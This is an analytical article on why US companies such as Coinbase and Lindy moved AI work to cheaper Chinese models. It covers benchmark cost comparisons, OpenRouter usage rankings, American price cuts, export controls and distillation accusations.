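Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its AI use to Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi because of rising fees. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote on 27 June that this and other steps had "cut our AI spend nearly in half".

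Nikkei Asia puts the price of GLM and Kimi at about a twentieth that of Anthropic's latest models. At that ratio, Coinbase could have halved its bill by switching models for work that made up 53% of it. Coinbase's other steps also saved money, so the work it switched probably made up a smaller share, unless its usage was growing quickly.

*Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) describes how Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, used GLM-5.2 for email, documents and calendar work. He moved many everyday tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its launch in July and found it "snappier" than Claude Fable. These are one person's choices and give little evidence of what Mozilla's other employees use.

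Comment.io, a new company building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, has stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth it if the company has to spend two or three more weeks fixing mistakes. He also said Comment.io currently gets American models' tokens at a large discount through monthly subscriptions, and would look at Chinese models if the discount ended.

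Lindy and Comment.io could both be right, because the benefit of switching depends on how large the AI bill is compared with wages. Suppose three weeks of an engineer's time costs $12,000 and a Chinese model costs a tenth as much as an American one. Switching then saves money only if the American model would have cost more than about $13,300 for the same work. A company that is a few weeks old may spend much less than that. Lindy's AI bill was larger than its payroll, so a 90% saving would have been enough to almost double its staff.

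### Dividing work between models

Many companies use both countries' models. In GMT8 Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic face valuation test on the eve of going public*, Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, describes companies that give most of the work to a cheap open-weight model, which calls an OpenAI or Anthropic model when it gets stuck. He sees this among the thousands of enterprise customers that use Databricks' gateway.

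This arrangement can give Chinese models a large lead in tokens while most of the money still goes to American developers. Suppose a company uses a Chinese model for 90% of its tokens, at a twentieth of the American price, and an American model for the rest. It spends about 86% less than it would using only the American model, but 69% of its spending still goes to the American developer.

Dividing work between models can also save a lot on a single project. *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (Constantin, 2026) cites an estimate by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, of the cost of building a web browser from scratch. The job cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 when Cursor split it between its own Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8.

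Security rules limit switching to Chinese models in some industries, though perhaps less than competitors suggest. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, says that banks and defence agencies avoid Chinese models regardless of price. Cohere sells models to those customers, so it benefits if others believe this. Quartz reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 has joined Claude and ChatGPT among the five most-used models on LaunchLemonade, an agent platform for regulated industries.

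### How common switching is

These cases show that companies can move real products to Chinese models, as Lindy did completely, but not how many have done so. Crivello says every founder he knows in AI has switched or is thinking about it, but those founders probably run start-ups with similar bills.

Public accounts could undercount both the companies that adopt Chinese models and those that drop them. NPR reports that many companies avoid publicising their use of these models because of political sensitivities, and a company that tried one and went back to Claude has little reason to announce it.

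Even well-known examples of companies using Chinese models can be uncertain. Nikkei Asia writes that Airbnb and Uber have acknowledged using Chinese AI internally. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025, but Uber didn't answer when NPR asked whether it used Chinese models.

Fortune (2026) quotes a warning against calling the trend a wholesale migration, because companies are mostly trying different models for different tasks. That description fits the Coinbase and Databricks accounts better than it fits Lindy's.

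### What cost $4,811 and $544

In May 2026, CNBC reported that Claude cost $4,811 and GLM $544 for the same work, which was a set of ten standard benchmarks. The figures are therefore the cost of testing the models, not what a company paid to run a product. Shopifreaks' *CNBC’s Deirdre Bosa argues cheap Chinese AI could derail OpenAI* (2026) attributes the comparison to the CNBC reporter Deirdre Bosa and the figures to Artificial Analysis.

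Artificial Analysis published similar totals itself. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) gives about $4,406 for Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives $547. CNBC probably compared these models or versions close to them. The firm multiplies the tokens each model uses by their list prices, so its published figures also give a rough breakdown:

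| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $5 | $1 |
| Output price per million tokens | $25 | $3.20 |
| Output tokens | 102 million | 110 million |
| Cost of output | $2,550 | $352 |
| Cost of input (the remainder) | $1,856 | $195 |
| Total | $4,406 | $547 |
| Score on the Intelligence Index | 57 | 50 |

Price per token explains most of the difference in cost. With GLM's token counts, Claude would have cost about $3,725, or 6.8 times as much as GLM. The rest of the eightfold gap comes from Claude's higher input use. The costs left after subtracting output imply that Claude used about 371 million input tokens and GLM about 195 million.

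The models took the same tests, but Claude scored 7 points higher. The totals include the cost of wrong answers and leave out discounts for cached input, which matter a great deal for agents.

Artificial Analysis (2026) began including those discounts in June, and the cost gap between Claude and DeepSeek became far larger. In CNBC's figures, Claude cost 4.5 times as much as DeepSeek ($4,811 against $1,071). In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro ($1.78 against $0.04).

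DeepSeek's discount on cached input is unusually large, which explains part of the change. Its output price also fell, from the $3.48 per million tokens that CAISI used to about $0.87 in July, though that cut may have come after the June test. Artificial Analysis had also changed its benchmarks. A claim that Chinese models are "nine times cheaper" therefore depends heavily on the model, the month and how much of the input is cached.

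### The claim of a global lead

Chinese state media usually present the ranking as a measure of global usage. Global Times did so in April, and in September China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) described Chinese models as "firmly holding the top spot globally". It quotes Hu Yanping, a professor at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, who attributes their lead to a wide choice of models, low prices, open weights and frequent releases.

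Some people outside China draw a similar conclusion. Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, calls OpenRouter the closest thing the AI industry has to a Nielsen rating. Minevich, a strategic partner at the investment firm Mayfield, thinks the US is ahead in capability but losing in distribution.

Comparing OpenRouter's rankings to Nielsen's television ratings doesn't work well. Nielsen estimates audiences from households it recruits to represent the viewing public. OpenRouter's data covers only customers who chose to use it, and they accounted for at most about 1.5% of the tokens processed worldwide in spring 2026. Nielsen also counts viewers, while OpenRouter counts tokens, and one developer's agent can use as many tokens as thousands of people.

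Nikkei Asia's count is further evidence that the newspaper totals overstate Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter. In the last week of June, it put Chinese models 78% ahead of US ones, while National Business Daily's short list put them ahead by almost five to one.

Minevich also argues that distribution creates lasting advantages, because developers build tools around the models they use. He compares Chinese open-weight models to Linux on servers and Android on phones. But OpenRouter's customers often change models within weeks. The argument is stronger for companies that download a model and retrain it on their own data. Minevich reports that Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times, though that figure doesn't measure how many companies have built on them.

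In the China Daily article, Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, says Chinese developers have become faster at moving a model from testing to release and bringing users with it. He adds that usage isn't the same as technological leadership or commercial success. OpenRouter's evidence supports this narrower claim better than it supports the claim of a world lead.

### Cheap tokens for agents

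OpenRouter's Chris Clark attributes Chinese models' lead to their use in US companies' agents, while Yang, a professor of strategy at the business school CEIBS, says price is the main reason. Yang thinks Chinese models are weaker at complex reasoning but do well on structured, repetitive tasks of moderate difficulty. Skilled developers can make up for many of these weaknesses by giving clear instructions and checking the results.

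The company accounts fit this explanation. Lindy's assistants do a high volume of routine work, and both Lindy and Coinbase acted because of their bills. But price became decisive only once the models were good enough for agents.

Yang also warns that a token count stops being useful once people treat it as a target, an example of Goodhart's law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested giving engineers token budgets worth half their salaries. If a company rewards staff for using tokens, they may run agents that accomplish little, and those tokens will still count in the ranking.

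Constantin reports that by July American companies had stopped competing to use the most tokens and started looking for the cheapest adequate model. That change could lower token totals if companies cut waste, or raise Chinese models' totals if companies move the same work to those models. Token use on OpenRouter has grown rapidly since July, which suggests that any reduction from cutting waste was small compared with new use.

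### Volume without matching revenue

*Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* notes that the lead in tokens hasn't necessarily brought a similar lead in revenue. Yicai makes the same point, and OpenRouter's spending data support it.

When Lindy switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek's model, Anthropic lost the whole account, and the company running DeepSeek's model gained an account worth about a tenth as much. So a shift to Chinese models can cost American developers far more revenue than it brings Chinese developers.

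How much business Chinese models take from US labs is disputed. A person familiar with OpenAI's thinking told CNBC in May that open models were useful for low-risk tasks but hadn't eroded OpenAI's core business, according to GMT8 Press. The same person said price pressure wasn't among the company's ten biggest concerns. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

### American prices and policy

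That cut was part of an effort to keep customers who were leaving for Chinese models, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). If high American prices drove those customers away, lower prices should bring some back.

Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives Luna's input price as $1 per million tokens before the cut and $0.20 after. Its Chinese rival, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost $0.14, according to Minevich, so Luna went from about seven times DeepSeek's price to 1.4 times.

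Luna led OpenRouter's ranking for a week in September, so an American model could win a lot of this traffic at a low enough price. But in the last full week of November, all the listed US models combined processed fewer tokens than Luna did in that September week.

Anthropic's recent price cuts also favour agents. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5 for new input and output, but 60% less for cached input. For a job with a million input tokens, 95% of them cached, and 10,000 output tokens, the cost falls from about $0.98 to $0.59, which matches Anthropic's estimate of a 40% saving on typical work.

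Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the spending-management company Ramp, told NPR in July that he was pessimistic about Chinese models because he expected American developers to respond. They did, but by late November Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was higher than when he spoke. Companies may need more time to adjust, and many of those that returned to American models could be buying directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, where OpenRouter wouldn't count them.

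Nikkei Asia emphasises policy instead, arguing that companies turned to Chinese models because they feared losing access to American ones without warning. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic temporarily suspended both. Chinese models' weekly token usage more than doubled between the end of May and the end of June.

The timing is weak evidence for this. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and had suspended it by 16 June, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and other Claude models remained available. Chinese models had already led the weekly count for six weeks, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. The listed US total also rose by about a third during June, whereas a loss of confidence in American models should have reduced it.

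The suspension may still have persuaded some companies to keep a second supplier ready, but Lindy and Coinbase gave cost as their reason.

### Government responses

American officials have mostly responded to the spread of Chinese models by questioning how developers built them. Chan and O'Brien report that in July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" but not necessarily illegal methods to build Kimi K3 from Claude Fable. The accusation concerns distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic had told US senators in June that Alibaba was behind the largest distillation attack it knew of. Beijing calls such claims "groundless".

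Distillation lets a developer avoid part of the cost of research by learning from a rival's model. If the accusations are true, Chinese models' low prices depend partly on American spending. The models would still be just as useful to a company like Lindy, at least while it can legally use them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the US could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology. eWeek also quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying officials were taking "a very close look" at how China spreads its AI.

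Sanctions would be hard to apply to open-weight models. Sanctions could stop American companies from paying Moonshot or using its API, but thousands of computers may already hold copies of the weights. Shinichi Takayanagi, an AI expert at Boston Consulting Group, told Nikkei Asia that suspensions and advance screening don't work well on models that anyone can copy. A ban on using the models would have to apply to American customers and inference providers.

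Minevich accepts restrictions for sensitive government and defence work but calls a general ban "a tariff on your own developers". He would rather the government encourage competitive American open-weight models, for example through its own purchasing. Companies have started to build them. In October, the American start-up Reflection released its first model, Beam, which Artificial Analysis ranked second among US open-weight models.

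Chinese state media have used the ranking for publicity abroad, reporting Chinese models' weekly lead in English, German and Korean. US companies' choice of Chinese models helps make this publicity persuasive, since loyalty to Chinese suppliers can't explain it.
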